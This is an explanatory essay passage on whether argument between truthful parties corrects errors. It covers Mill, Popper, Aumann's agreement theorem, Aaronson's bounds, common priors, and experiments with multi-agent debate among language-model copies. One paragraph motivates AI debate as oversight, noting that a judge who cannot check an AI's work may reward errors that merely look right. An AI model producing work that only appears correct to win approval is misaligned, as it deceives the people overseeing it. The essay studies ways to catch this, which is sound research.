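# Does argument between truthful opponents lead to the truth? How debate corrects errors, and when it fails

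## What it means for argument to correct errors

People have long used argument to find out who is wrong. Courts put two advocates in front of a jury, and scientists publish criticism of each other's results. Many people still hope that argument leads to the truth. In December 2025, the editor-in-chief of the broadcaster CBS announced a series of televised debates by insisting that people can reach the truth only by speaking to one another (quoted in Boyd, 2026, *Why Debate?*). Whether that is true depends a good deal on who is arguing, what they know, and what counts as success.

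Suppose two sisters, Ruth and Joan, look after their father's house, and a brown stain has appeared on a bedroom ceiling. Ruth thinks rain is coming through the roof, while Joan thinks a pipe on the attic water tank is leaking. Neither of them lies. Each is an *arguer*, a party who defends a position with reasons, and the statements they offer as reasons are *premises*. Ruth's premise is that the stain darkened after a storm in March, and Joan's is that the plaster was wet during a dry fortnight in May. If Ruth would give up her view on learning that the plaster was wet in dry weather, then Joan's premise is a *crux*, a premise on which the disagreement depends. Their father will pay for the repair but can no longer climb into the attic, so he listens to both daughters and decides whether to call a roofer or a plumber. He is a *judge*, a third party who hears the arguers and gives a verdict,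 usually knowing less than they do. Arguers whose contest a judge decides are *debaters*.

### Agreement, verdicts and corrected errors

The argument could go well in three different ways, which people often run together.

The sisters might agree on the wrong answer. Joan might get tired, or defer to Ruth because Ruth is older, and then both would blame the roof even though the tank was leaking. *Convergence* is movement towards one answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

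Or the father might reach the right verdict even if neither daughter changes her mind. He hears about the dry fortnight and rings a plumber, while Ruth still blames the roof. But he might also ring the plumber because plumbers are cheaper, and be right by luck, so one correct verdict is little evidence that the method works. We would need to know how often he is right after listening to his daughters, and how often he would have been right without listening to them.

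Or the sisters might each correct some of their own errors. Ruth learns that the March storm hit the side of the house where the roof is sound, and Joan learns that a plumber replaced the pipe she suspected. Each has dropped a false belief, though they may still disagree about the ceiling. The philosopher Karl Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, valued discussion for this kind of correction. He hoped that the participants would "to some extent, change their minds, and part as wiser men", though he denied that critical discussion always leads to agreement.

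John Stuart Mill expected less of the participants than Popper did. In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), he conceded that free discussion often makes partisans more sectarian, because they reject a truth more violently when an opponent proclaims it. He thought the benefit goes to "the calmer and more disinterested bystander". Mill therefore hoped mostly that debate would correct the errors of bystanders, while Popper hoped it would correct those of the participants, and evidence for one of these effects does not establish the other.

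### Truthful in what sense, symmetric in what respect

Suppose Joan says that the tank is forty years old. She is *sincere* if she believes it, *correct* if the tank is that old, and *complete* if she leaves out nothing she knows that bears on the ceiling. A speaker can easily have one of these qualities without the others. If Joan's father once told her the wrong date and she repeats it, she is sincere but mistaken. If Ruth describes the March storm accurately but doesn't mention the dripping she heard in the attic on a fine day, everything she says is true, yet her father may end up further from the answer than if she had said nothing. *Truthful*, used alone, means only sincere. A truthful arguer asserts only what she believes, but she may still be wrong or leave things out.

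Mill counted the suppression of facts and arguments among the gravest offences in controversy, but he observed that people who are neither ignorant nor incompetent continually do it "in perfect good faith", so one can rarely blame them for it. *Verifiable evidence* is evidence that an arguer can withhold but not forge. For example, Joan can leave a plumber's dated invoice in a drawer, but she would struggle to fake one.

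We might want more from an arguer than sincerity. *Discursive Integrity and the Principles of Responsible Public Debate*, a paper on political argument, distinguishes *expressive sincerity* from *discursive integrity*, which is roughly the ability and willingness to back up what one says, or adjust it, when somebody disagrees. If Joan says what she thinks and leaves at the first question, she is sincere, but Ruth can't find out where Joan went wrong.

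Arguers are *symmetric* when they are alike in some respect, and it matters which. The sisters have symmetric rules if each gets the same time and the same right to question the other. Their information is asymmetric if only Joan has been in the attic, and their skill is asymmetric if only Ruth is a barrister. If the father says he will ring the roofer unless Joan can show that the cause is the tank, he has put the burden of proof on her, so Ruth wins by default if the evidence doesn't settle the question.

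Mill wrote that on the great practical questions, people must defend opposing opinions "with equal talent and energy" as well as with equal freedom, or one side will get more than its due. Rules can provide the freedom but not the talent. He also noticed that a rule that treats both sides the same may affect them unequally. People who hold the prevailing opinion can abuse their opponents with little risk, while dissenters have to be carefully moderate to get a hearing at all.

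Popper took an unusual view of the burden of proof. In his 1960 lecture *On the Sources of Knowledge and of Ignorance*, he imagined someone asking him how he knew that a claim of his was true. He replied that he did not know, that the claim was a guess, and that the questioner could help by criticising it as severely as possible. On this view, a person who makes a claim does not have to prove it, as a prosecutor must in a criminal court, and it is the critic's job to find the fault.

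### What keeps truthful people opposed

A person's conclusion depends on her evidence, how she reasons from it, and what she assumed before she had it. Two sincere people who disagree therefore differ in at least one of these.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the differences easy to see. Assume for the moment that the stain has exactly one cause, the roof or the tank. Then:

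odds on the roof after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if it is the roof ÷ probability of the evidence if it is the tank)

Suppose both sisters start at even odds between the roof and the tank. Ruth has seen only the darkening in March. Suppose that is three times as likely if the roof leaks as if the tank does. Her odds for the roof are then 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. Joan has felt only the wet plaster in May. If that is six times as likely when the tank leaks, her odds for the roof are 1 to 6, or about 14 per cent. Now they tell each other what they observed. If the two observations are independent given the cause, each sister should multiply her starting odds of 1 by 3 and divide by 6. Both then arrive at odds of 1 to 2 for the roof, or about 33 per cent.

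If they still disagreed at that point, the cause might be a difference in reasoning, such as an arithmetic mistake by one of them or a disagreement about how much weight to give the wet plaster. But suppose instead that Ruth had started at 4 to 1 for the roof because the house is old. With all the evidence shared, she ends at 2 to 1 for the roof and Joan at 2 to 1 for the tank. Further discussion of what they saw won't close that gap, because it comes from their different starting odds. Parties who hold the same probabilities before either sees any private evidence have a *common prior*, which Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem about agreement requires.

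So at least one sister has something to learn. If they have different evidence, one of them lacks something the other has. If they reason from the same premises to contradictory conclusions, at least one has made a mistake in her reasoning. Different starting assumptions are a harder case. At least one of the two contradictory conclusions is still false, but there may be no missing fact or faulty step for the other sister to point out.

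Elliot Temple, a philosophy writer who builds on Popper's work, rests much of his case for debate on this observation. In *In Defense of Debate* (2026), he argues that when two people hold contradictory beliefs, at least one is wrong, and that they can usually find the cause fairly quickly by tracing each position back to its premises. Typically one person hasn't seen a piece of evidence, disputes it, or thinks an argument contains a logical error. Tristan Trim, whose comments prompted the essay, had objected that even knowing that somebody is wrong takes a lot of work, since both people can be right and merely be using words differently. That seems a fair point. If Ruth counts the seal around the tank's overflow pipe as part of the roof, the sisters may be describing the same hole.

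Both sides of a dispute can also be partly right, or both can be wrong. Mill thought that rival doctrines more often "share the truth between them" than divide into one true and one false. In the sisters' case, the roof and the tank may both be leaking. Or the stain may be condensation, in which case both sisters are wrong and neither has any reason to raise the possibility.

### The classical case for criticism

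Mill reckoned that ninety-nine people in a hundred cannot judge a matter that is not self-evident, and that most of the eminent men of every past generation held opinions that later generations know to be wrong. Yet sensible opinions seem on the whole to outnumber foolish ones. Mill's explanation was that people can correct their mistakes "by discussion and experience". Experience alone is not enough, because people have to discuss the facts to work out what they mean.

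Mill concluded from this that we may presume an opinion true only if everybody has been free to refute it and nobody has, so we cannot assume it true in order to forbid the attempt. He also thought that a student needs to hear the opposing case from people who believe it and will do their utmost for it, because a student who hears it only from his own teachers, with their answers attached, has not really met it. He made an exception for mathematics, where all the argument is on one side.

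But Mill called the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution a pleasant falsehood, and listed many religious reformers whom the authorities had suppressed. He thought truth's advantage was that people keep rediscovering it until one rediscovery falls in a tolerant period, which may take centuries.

Popper added an account of why criticism should work better than proof. In his view, scientific knowledge grows when people make guesses and then try to refute them. No number of successes establishes a guess, but a contradiction shows that something in it is false. If Ruth thinks rain is the only source of the water, any number of wet ceilings after storms will fit her theory. One ceiling that gets wetter through a long drought counts heavily against it. Ruth still doesn't know where the water comes from, but she has removed a mistake and has a better idea of what the right answer has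 to explain.

He therefore wanted to ask how people can hope to detect and eliminate error, instead of which sources of knowledge are reliable. His answer in *On the Sources of Knowledge and of Ignorance* was that they should criticise other people's theories and, if they can train themselves to do it, their own. Self-criticism is highly desirable but not essential, because others may do the job. Adversarial argument relies on this division of labour, so Ruth need not be good at doubting herself as long as Joan is there to doubt her.

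Popper required arguers to be ready to learn from each other, and many debaters are not. He did not require arguers to share basic assumptions, and he thought a discussion was more fruitful the more their backgrounds differed. For opinions in general, he recommended two courtroom rules, that one should hear both sides and that a party to a case is not a good judge of it. Temple disagrees that arguers must be ready to learn from each other. He holds that debate can be productive even between people with adversarial attitudes, if they keep to a specific contradiction and follow a method.

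Mill and Popper make a strong case that criticism can correct errors that would otherwise survive, but neither estimates how often it does. Mill infers the power of discussion largely from the fact that human affairs are no worse than they are. Both arguments also require that somebody who sees the error speaks up and that somebody who hears the criticism recognises that it is sound.

### When people with the evidence stay silent

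Temple had trusted people to point out errors. In *A Plan for Making Progress* he argued that debate makes it possible to correct errors, and that people who refuse to debate can stay wrong even when someone alive knows the correction and would share it. He wanted public intellectuals to publish policies stating which debates they would accept. He has guaranteed a debate to anyone who meets some minimal conditions and claims to know that Temple is mistaken about something important.

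In *I Changed My Mind about Error-Correcting Debate, Misogyny and More* (2026), he reported that this had worked less well than he expected. He used to assume that if he told a forum of a dozen active, reasonable members that sexism at work is rare, and nobody contradicted him, then none of them had seen blatant examples of it. He now thinks that people who have seen it will often say nothing, even on forums devoted to rational criticism.

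How strongly silence counts as evidence depends on how often members speak up when they have something to report. Suppose that all twelve members have contrary evidence and decide independently whether to mention it. If each speaks up half the time, the chance that all twelve stay silent is 1 in 4,096, so silence is excellent evidence that they have nothing to report. If each speaks up only one time in twenty, that chance rises to 54 per cent, and silence is very weak evidence.

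Open invitations also failed on other subjects. He had dismissed *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book on pesticides, because of its critics' summaries, and could find no admirer of the book to give him useful criticism. He changed his mind when he read it himself, and has since been unable to find an opponent of the book who will debate him. He also came to think that the best-known advocates of a position often use poor arguments when better ones exist, so a person can listen to both sides in good faith and still miss the best case for either.

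This is one man's account of his own discussions, so it can't show how common such silence is. The mechanism is plausible, though, and Mill had described something like it. He argued that social disapproval leads people to disguise their heretical opinions, which then never get a thorough discussion. Temple still considers debate a good method, though less effective than he had believed, and thinks no better one is easily available. In the later *In Defense of Debate*, he calls openness to debate his "main answer" to the question of how others would correct him.

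### Judges who cannot check the work

AI developers care whether argument corrects errors because they may need people to judge work that is beyond those people's own ability. A person who supervises or trains an AI system may have to approve a proof or a long program that she could not have written and cannot check line by line. Her approval then depends on how good the work looks to her, and if she rewards the system for work she approves, she may be rewarding errors she cannot see. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI proposed having two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. They hoped that the judge could recognise a flaw she would not have found alone if an opponent pointed it out.

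The usual way to test whether an opponent helps is to compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears only one adviser, who may be defending the right or the wrong answer. The father would hear only Joan, for example, and then decide whether to believe her. Mill thought that very few people judge well between two sides when only one has an advocate present. If he was right, the father should choose the correct tradesman more often after hearing both daughters than after hearing only one.

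## Exchanging opinions: when truthful parties agree, and when agreement is wrong

When Ruth and Joan compared notes about the ceiling, each told the other what she had seen. Exchanging only their probabilities might have been enough. Suppose Ruth says she is 75 per cent sure that the roof is the cause, Joan says she is 14 per cent sure, and neither mentions the storm or the wet plaster. If Joan knows that Ruth started at even odds, she can work out that Ruth saw something three times as likely with a leaking roof as with a leaking tank. Ruth can do the same with Joan's number. If they also know that their two pieces of evidence are independent given the cause, both reach 33 per cent, just as they did when they shared their observations.

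So a bare opinion can convey evidence. Economists and computer scientists have studied how much of that evidence the other party can learn from it when both parties are truthful and reason perfectly. Under some strong assumptions, such parties always end up agreeing, but their shared estimate may be far from the one their combined evidence supports.

### Why ideal reasoners cannot agree to disagree

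A person's *posterior* for an event is the probability they give it after taking their evidence into account. The main result, proved by the game theorist Robert Aumann in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), is that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. This holds even if the two have quite different evidence and neither knows what the other's evidence is.

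Something is *common knowledge* between two people when both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that she knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each thinks she is the only one who knows. Once a student says it openly, everybody knows that everybody knows. Two sisters who tell each other their probabilities face to face, and trust each other, make those probabilities common knowledge in the same way.

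Aumann published the theorem "with some diffidence" because the proof is so easy. It starts with a list of all the possible states of the world, each with its prior probability. Ruth's evidence sorts these states into groups whose members she cannot tell apart. Joan's evidence sorts the same states into different groups. The smallest set of states that the sisters commonly know to contain the true one can be built either from whole groups of Ruth's or from whole groups of Joan's.

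If Ruth's posterior is common knowledge, it must be the same in every one of her groups inside that set. If it is 75 per cent in each group, the average across the groups is also 75 per cent, so that is the event's probability across the whole set. By the same reasoning, the event's probability across the set equals Joan's posterior. Ruth and Joan share one prior, so the event has only one probability across the set, and their posteriors must be equal.

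Aumann showed with a small example that two people can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. There are four equally likely states, and Ruth and Joan each assess the probability that the true state is 1 or 4. Ruth can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, while Joan can tell only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or is 4. If the true state is 1, Ruth's probability is 1/2 and Joan's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's number without hearing it. They can still differ because Joan doesn't know that Ruth knows Joan's probability. Joan thinks the state might be 3, in which case Ruth would have to allow for state 4 and would not know whether Joan's probability was 1/3 or 1.

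If the sisters now say their numbers aloud, the difference disappears. Ruth learns nothing about the state from Joan's 1/3, because she already knows that it is 1 or 2. But Joan's 1/3 makes it common knowledge that the state isn't 4, so Ruth would say 0 if the state were 3. When Ruth says 1/2 instead, Joan can exclude state 3, which leaves her with states 1 and 2, and she moves to 1/2 as well.

### How the exchange reaches agreement

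Aumann expected that people who kept exchanging posteriors would revise them until they were equal. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved this in 1982 for any finite set of states, as they recall in *Rational Dialogues* (2023). The two people take turns stating their current probabilities, and each time the listener rules out every state in which the speaker would have stated a different probability.

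Suppose a friend draws one of nine cards, numbered 1 to 9, and asks the sisters for the probability that it is a 3 or a 4. The friend tells Ruth only whether the card is in {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} or {7, 8, 9}. He tells Joan only whether it is in {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} or {9}. Both sisters know these rules. The card is the 1.

| Speaker | Probability | Her reason | What anyone listening can infer |
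|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1/3 | The card is 1, 2 or 3, and one of these counts | It is not 7, 8 or 9, or she would have said 0 |
| Joan | 1/2 | The card is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and two of these count | It is not 5 or 6, or she would have said 0 |
| Ruth | 1/3 | The card is still 1, 2 or 3 | It is not 4, or she would now have said 1 |
| Joan | 1/3 | The card is 1, 2 or 3 | Nothing new |

At the third step Ruth repeats the number she gave at the first, and this changes Joan's mind. By then Ruth knows that the card is no higher than 4, so if it were the 4, she would be certain and would have changed her number. Since she didn't, Joan learns that the card isn't the 4.

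Such an exchange has to end because there are only finitely many states for the announcements to eliminate. Once nobody would learn anything from further announcements, the opinions are common knowledge and, by Aumann's theorem, they are equal.

The sisters have agreed on 1/3, and the card is neither a 3 nor a 4. Neither sister has made a mistake, because together they know only that the card is 1, 2 or 3. Even a perfect exchange of opinions can bring the parties only as far as their joint evidence supports. If that evidence is thin or misleading, the agreed opinion will be too.

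The path to agreement can be strange. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in the 2023 paper that nearly any finite sequence of opinions could be the start of a conversation between two perfectly rational people. The only exception is that if one party gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, the other must accept it immediately. For example, one party may keep repeating one number and the other a different one for as many rounds as we like, until one of them suddenly gives in. In another of their examples, the parties take turns saying 1/4 four times in a row and then both move to 3/4.

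So someone who sees only a transcript of the numbers can't conclude from a long disagreement that either party is being unreasonable, or from a period of agreement that they have finished learning from each other.

### How much talk agreement takes

Reaching agreement might take a very long time. Two people could always agree by telling each other everything they have ever learned, but nobody lives long enough to do that. Aaronson had conjectured that honest, rational people fail to agree in practice because agreeing takes too long, but in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) he proved that this isn't the reason.

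His bound allows for a small gap, ε, between the two opinions and a small probability, δ, that the gap ends up larger. Two people with a common prior then need to exchange at most on the order of 1/(δε²) messages. For a gap of 0.1 and a 10 per cent chance of failure, the bound is 1,000 times some constant. Surprisingly, it doesn't depend on how much either party knows, so it is the same for two professors as for two children. The messages can also be short, since two bits each are enough to report roughly which way one's opinion has moved.

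Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, explain a generalised version of the proof by imagining an outsider, Charlie, who hears the whole conversation and knows nothing else. As long as the parties disagree by more than the permitted amount, their messages reduce Charlie's expected error by at least some fixed quantity. His expected error is limited at the start and cannot fall below zero, so the parties must agree to within that amount after a limited number of rounds.

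Even a short conversation may require an enormous amount of thought. To interpret "1/3" correctly, Joan has to consider every state in which Ruth would have said it. Aaronson devised a procedure that lets parties with limited computing power imitate perfect reasoners, but its running time is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). When ε and δ are both 0.1, that exponent is on the order of a billion. He concedes that the procedure isn't practical, though he expected others to improve it.

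He also derived a prediction that people can check against their own arguments. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that engineers will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice is about to tell him that she thinks it is 90 per cent. If the two are perfect reasoners with a common prior, she should expect him to move to 90 per cent on average. He may land on 85 or 95 because he will combine her evidence with his own, but she has no reason to think that his will pull the result in one direction. Most people would instead guess that he might go up to 10 or 15 per cent out of politeness, which suggests that ordinary disagreements don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

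### Agreeing without knowing

Aaronson's bound is only about agreement, and he remarks that whether the parties' opinions match reality is irrelevant to it. Frongillo and colleagues give a simple case in which they don't. Ruth and Joan each toss a fair coin, see only their own result, and state the probability that the coins match. Ruth has seen heads, and Joan's coin is equally likely to be heads or tails, so Ruth says 1/2. Joan says 1/2 for the same reason. They agree at once, their agreement is common knowledge, and they could keep repeating "1/2" without learning anything. Yet together they have enough information to answer with certainty, and if either told the other her result, the other would know whether the coins match.

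The same thing could easily happen with the ceiling. Suppose Ruth has kept a diary of the days when it rained, and Joan has kept one of the days when the stain grew. Each sister can learn almost nothing about the cause from her own diary alone, so both might sincerely report even odds and conclude that they have nothing to argue about. If they compared the diaries, they might find the cause in a minute.

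An online review of the 1982 paper, also titled *We Can't Disagree Forever*, explains that such cases are rare in a mathematical sense because they depend on an exact tie. The reviewer illustrates this with very slightly unfair dice, but coins work too. If each coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, Ruth will say 51 per cent after seeing heads and 49 per cent after seeing tails. Joan can now tell from Ruth's answer how Ruth's coin landed, so she knows whether the two coins match.

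This works only if Ruth reports her opinion to the nearest percentage point and Joan takes the difference between 49 and 51 seriously. People who say "about fifty-fifty" lose the information again. Exact ties may be rare, but people round their opinions so heavily that near-ties will often have the same effect.

Parties who already agree can also learn from each other. In another of the review's examples, a coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and it lands on the favoured side 90 per cent of the time. Someone flips it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the two flips, chosen at random, and neither knows which flip the other saw. Both see heads, so both think it 90 per cent likely that the coin favours heads. When Abigail tells Benjamin her estimate, he raises his to about 94 per cent, because she may have seen a different flip.

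But 94 per cent is a compromise between two possibilities. Their joint evidence supports only 90 per cent if they saw the same flip, and about 99 per cent if they saw different flips. They could find out which by asking each other one question about what they saw, but exchanging more probabilities won't tell them. The reviewer concludes that people who try to imitate this process will soon be unable to say what the other's number implies, and will do better to share their observations and analysis.

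### When agreement does imply accuracy

With both the coins and the diaries, each piece of evidence is worth more to someone who already has the other. Economists call such evidence *complements*. Two plumbers' reports on the same tank are *substitutes*, because the second report is worth less to someone who has read the first. In the extreme case, both sisters have seen exactly the same thing, and hearing from the second adds nothing.

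Frongillo and colleagues proved that parties who nearly agree are also nearly accurate if their evidence consists of substitutes. Ruth's and Joan's evidence are substitutes if learning Ruth's is never more valuable to someone who has Joan's than to someone who lacks it. The value of evidence is how much it lowers the expected squared error of a person's estimate. The condition must hold at the outset and after any partial conversation that has narrowed down what each of them might have seen.

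The two coins violate the condition about as badly as possible. A person who knows neither coin has an expected squared error of 1/4. Learning Ruth's coin alone leaves the error at 1/4, but learning it after Joan's reduces the error to zero.

"Accurate" here means only close to the estimate the parties would reach if they pooled all their evidence, which is the most they could hope for. If both sisters' evidence points to the wrong culprit, they can be perfectly accurate in this sense and still call the wrong tradesman.

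Let ε now be a quarter of the expected squared difference between the two opinions. By the theorem, the expected squared distance of each opinion from the pooled estimate is then at most 10 times the cube root of ε. This guarantee is weak, because to be sure that their opinions are typically within 10 percentage points of the pooled estimate, the parties have to be typically within about 0.006 percentage points of each other. But the bound covers the worst case, and many pairs will presumably do far better. If the evidence only roughly satisfies the condition, the possible error grows only by the amount of the violation.

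It follows that when the evidence consists of substitutes, parties who agree closely for several rounds cannot then disagree sharply, though this can happen with other kinds of evidence.

Whether two parties closely agree depends on how agreement is measured. Suppose one party thinks a catastrophe has a one in a hundred chance of happening and the other thinks the chance is one in ten billion. The squared difference is tiny, so by that measure they agree, though they would probably disagree about whether to buy insurance. Frongillo and colleagues therefore extended both their own theorem and Aaronson's to a broad family of other measures, including one under which these two estimates are very far apart.

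The theorem doesn't establish how often the evidence in real disputes satisfies the condition. Perhaps two people who have read the same newspapers mostly hold substitutes. Specialists from different fields, whom we would most want to hear from together, seem more likely to hold complements. If so, their agreement would be the least informative unless they also explain it.

### Whether people start from the same place

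All of these results assume a common prior. A person's stated probability depends on both what she assumed and what she has seen, and the listener has to separate the two.

This is difficult even when the priors are the same. Aumann imagines two people who each toss the same coin in private, with no idea at first how biased it is. One reports that the chance of heads on the next toss is 2/3. That is the right estimate after one toss that lands heads, but also after four tosses with three heads. The listener can't tell which the speaker saw, and so can't tell how much weight to give the estimate. In Aumann's setting, the two will eventually agree if they keep exchanging estimates, because they also share a prior about how many tosses each was likely to get.

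When the priors differ, the parties can go wrong without noticing. In one version of the sisters' dispute, Ruth starts at 4 to 1 for the roof because the house is old. After the March storm her odds are 12 to 1, and she says she is 92 per cent sure. Joan, who started at even odds, assumes that Ruth did too, and concludes that Ruth must have seen something twelve times as likely with a leaking roof. Combining that with her own evidence of 6 to 1 for the tank, Joan arrives at 2 to 1 for the roof. Ruth, who knows Joan's starting odds, also arrives at 2 to 1, so they agree on 67 per cent. But Joan has adopted Ruth's assumption about old houses without hearing it. Given her own even prior and both sisters' evidence, she should be at 33 per cent.

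The economist John Harsanyi defended the assumption of a common prior in 1968, arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. Aumann admitted that his theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree strongly. He didn't think this evidence was conclusive, because each of them may suspect the other of a systematic bias in reasoning.

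Stephen Morris, another economist, made the objection more strongly in 1995. He argued that people with common priors could never publicly disagree about anything. Apparently rational people do so all the time, so a theory that assumes common priors will fail to explain important features of the world.

Aaronson defends the assumption by asking where different priors could have come from. If Ruth and Joan disagree because they had different teachers or friends, then they had the same prior before the first such influence, and they really differ in experience. Further back, the only remaining difference might be genetic, and Aaronson asks why Ruth should trust an opinion that she would not hold if her genes had been different.

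This is a good reason for Ruth to be less confident once she discovers that her starting point differs from Joan's, but a weaker reason to think that their starting points are the same. A newborn assigns no probabilities to claims about roofs, and it isn't obvious that the sisters ever held the same complete set of opinions and from then on revised them only by Bayes' rule.

The philosopher Harvey Lederman has a different reply to Morris. His paper *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* shows that Aumann's proof relies on more than his statement of the theorem suggests. Besides sharing a prior and updating on it correctly, the two people must commonly know which prior they share and that each of them updates by Bayes' rule. They must also commonly know that each of them learns only true things, and that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it. Lederman weakens each of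 these common-knowledge requirements in turn and constructs cases in which the parties still disagree. In his cases both people have the same prior, reason correctly and learn only truths, and each one's opinion is common knowledge, but they lack common knowledge about each other's reasoning.

If Lederman is right, a lasting disagreement between two scientists doesn't prove that they have different priors or that one of them is irrational. One may only have wrongly suspected the other of being irrational, or suspected that the other had the same suspicion about them. That would make the theorem less paradoxical, but also much less useful for predicting what real people will do. Small departures from a common prior weaken the theorem less, since two people whose priors are close, in a suitable sense, will also have close opinions once those opinions are common knowledge.

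Other economists have dropped the assumption. *Public Disagreement* (Sethi and Yildiz, 2009) presents a model to explain why social groups hold such different beliefs. People in the model start from different priors, receive private information and communicate until their beliefs are public, but those beliefs may still differ.

### The disagreement that survives public debate

People who disagree may settle some of their differences but not others. Spector (2000), in *Rational Debate and One-Dimensional Conflict*, studied a large population that has to make a collective decision with several parts, such as how much to tax, how much to spend on schools and how strictly to police. Everyone wants the same outcomes, but people have different beliefs about what each policy would achieve. They communicate publicly and repeatedly. Spector showed that, under specific assumptions, the disagreement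 eventually either vanishes or shrinks to a single dimension, with any remaining differences lying along one line, like positions from left to right in politics.

Spector did not assume that everyone is truthful, so his explanation depends on when people can believe each other. Suppose two people disagree only about whether taxes should be higher or lower. Each would like to pull the decision her own way, so each has a motive to overstate her evidence, and the other has reason to discount it. If they disagree about several matters at once, some questions will not bear on their conflict. Neither gains by misleading the other on those questions, so they can communicate credibly and learn. Communication stops when the only disagreement left is the one on which neither believes the other.

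Spector suggested that this might be why political conflict in many countries seems to run along one main dimension, though there are other possible explanations, such as parties that bundle unrelated issues together. In his model, people cannot resolve their disagreement on the last remaining dimension because they cannot trust what their opponents report about it. Truthful arguers might still reach agreement if they offer evidence that the other side can check for itself.

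### Language models that read each other's answers

Programmers have set up a similar exchange of opinions between several copies of a language model. They give each copy the same question, show it the others' answers, and let it revise its own. After a few rounds, they take the most common answer. Yilun Du and colleagues popularized the method in 2023 with *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Researchers call it "multi-agent debate", although the copies aren't assigned sides and no judge picks a winner.

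Groups of copies often do better than one copy, which might be because they exchange answers or because they vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the two effects by also taking a vote on the copies' first answers, before any copy had seen another's. It tested groups of five copies on seven sets of questions, which covered arithmetic, school mathematics, professional medicine, formal logic, common sense (two sets) and judging which of two replies people would prefer. The two models in the main comparison, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, are small and date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems, though the comparison between methods may carry over.

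The table gives the percentage of correct answers when every copy saw all the other copies' answers, as in Du's method.

| Method | Qwen, arithmetic | Qwen, medicine | Qwen, average of all seven | Llama, average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 81.4 | 78.7 | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Five copies, two rounds of exchange | 76.0 | 80.5 | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Five copies, five rounds of exchange | 67.0 | 80.5 | 70.5 | 67.6 |
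| Vote on five first answers, no exchange | 99.0 | 79.4 | 76.9 | 72.4 |

On average the plain vote did best for both models. On arithmetic, the five copies of Qwen would have got 99 per cent right had they voted immediately, but they got 67 per cent right after five rounds of reading each other's answers. Exchanging answers helped slightly on medicine and on one of the common-sense sets. Two other arrangements also did worse than the vote on average. In one, each copy saw only some of the others' answers, and in the other, a central copy combined the answers. Choi and colleagues write that exchange consistently beats a single copy, but in their own averages Qwen did slightly worse after five rounds than one copy alone.

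They repeated part of the test with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. On school mathematics, a single copy got 75.7 per cent right, the best exchange 94.0 and the vote 94.3. They also gave the copies different roles. With a team that included a "doctor" and a "psychologist", exchange got 84.2 per cent of the medical questions right, against 82.4 for the vote. With a similar team on school mathematics, the vote was clearly ahead, at 93.7 per cent to 89.0.

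Choi and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model in which each copy has an urn of balls marked with answers. Each copy answers by drawing a ball and putting it back, so if its urn starts with six balls marked with the right answer and four with a wrong one, it is right 60 per cent of the time. It then looks at all five copies' answers, including its own, and adds a matching ball to its urn for each one. On average three of the five answers are right, so the urn goes from 6 right balls out of 10 to 9 out of 15, which is still 60 per cent. In any particular run the share of right balls may go up or down, and early chance shifts tend to last, but the expected share never changes. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected next value is always its present value a *martingale*.

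A vote, by contrast, improves on the individual copies. If five copies answer independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority will be right 68 per cent of the time. With 25 copies, it will be right about 85 per cent of the time. Choi and colleagues prove that voting also helps when there are many possible answers, as long as the right one is more likely than any other single answer. Exchanging answers first makes the vote slightly less accurate. In the urn example, a vote after one round is right 67.5 per cent of the time instead of 68.3, because the same lucky or unlucky draws have now influenced all five copies.

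Ruth and Joan gain from exchanging opinions, while the copies don't, because Joan has been in the attic and can give Ruth fresh evidence. A perfect reasoner's opinion is also a martingale, meaning that she never expects her next opinion to be higher or lower than her present one. But fresh evidence does tend to raise her belief in whatever is actually true. Suppose Ruth starts at 50 per cent for the roof, and the roof really is leaking. If a piece of evidence takes her to 75 per cent three times out of four, and to 25 per cent otherwise, she ends up at 62.5 per cent on average. In the urn model, a copy counts another copy's answer as evidence even though it is only another draw from beliefs identical to its own.

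The theorem therefore depends on two assumptions. The first is that the others' average belief in the right answer equals the copy's own, which is more natural for identical copies than for a group of different models. The second is that copies only count each other's answers, and never read another's reasoning and notice that it is better. Choi and colleagues checked the prediction by tracking the average accuracy of individual copies from round to round, and describe the results as essentially flat. Even if individual accuracy stays flat, the group's voted answer can get worse, because copies that have read each other's answers tend to make the same mistakes, and a vote then corrects fewer of them. On formal logic, Qwen's copies scored 54.0 per cent when they voted immediately and 47.6 per cent after five rounds of exchange.

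To see how much an exchange could gain if right answers had some advantage, the researchers ran a version in which any copy that reached the correct answer had to keep it. After five rounds, Qwen's average rose to 82.9 per cent, compared with 76.9 for the vote. This version needs the answer key, so it can't be used on questions whose answers aren't already known. Two substitutes that favoured the majority's answer did better than ordinary exchange, but neither matched the average of a simple vote. To improve on a vote, the copies would need a way to tell a right answer from a popular one, which they might get by checking one another's reasons.

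## Testing each other's premises: which errors an opponent can catch

A reason gives the listener more to check than a bare answer does. When Joan says she is 14 per cent sure that the roof is the cause, Ruth can only decide how much weight to give the number. When Joan says that the plaster got wet in a dry fortnight, so the water can't have come through the roof, Ruth can ask whether the plaster was wet and whether the conclusion follows. An opponent can find particular mistakes this way, but she is much better able to find some kinds than others.

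### Prover and Skeptic

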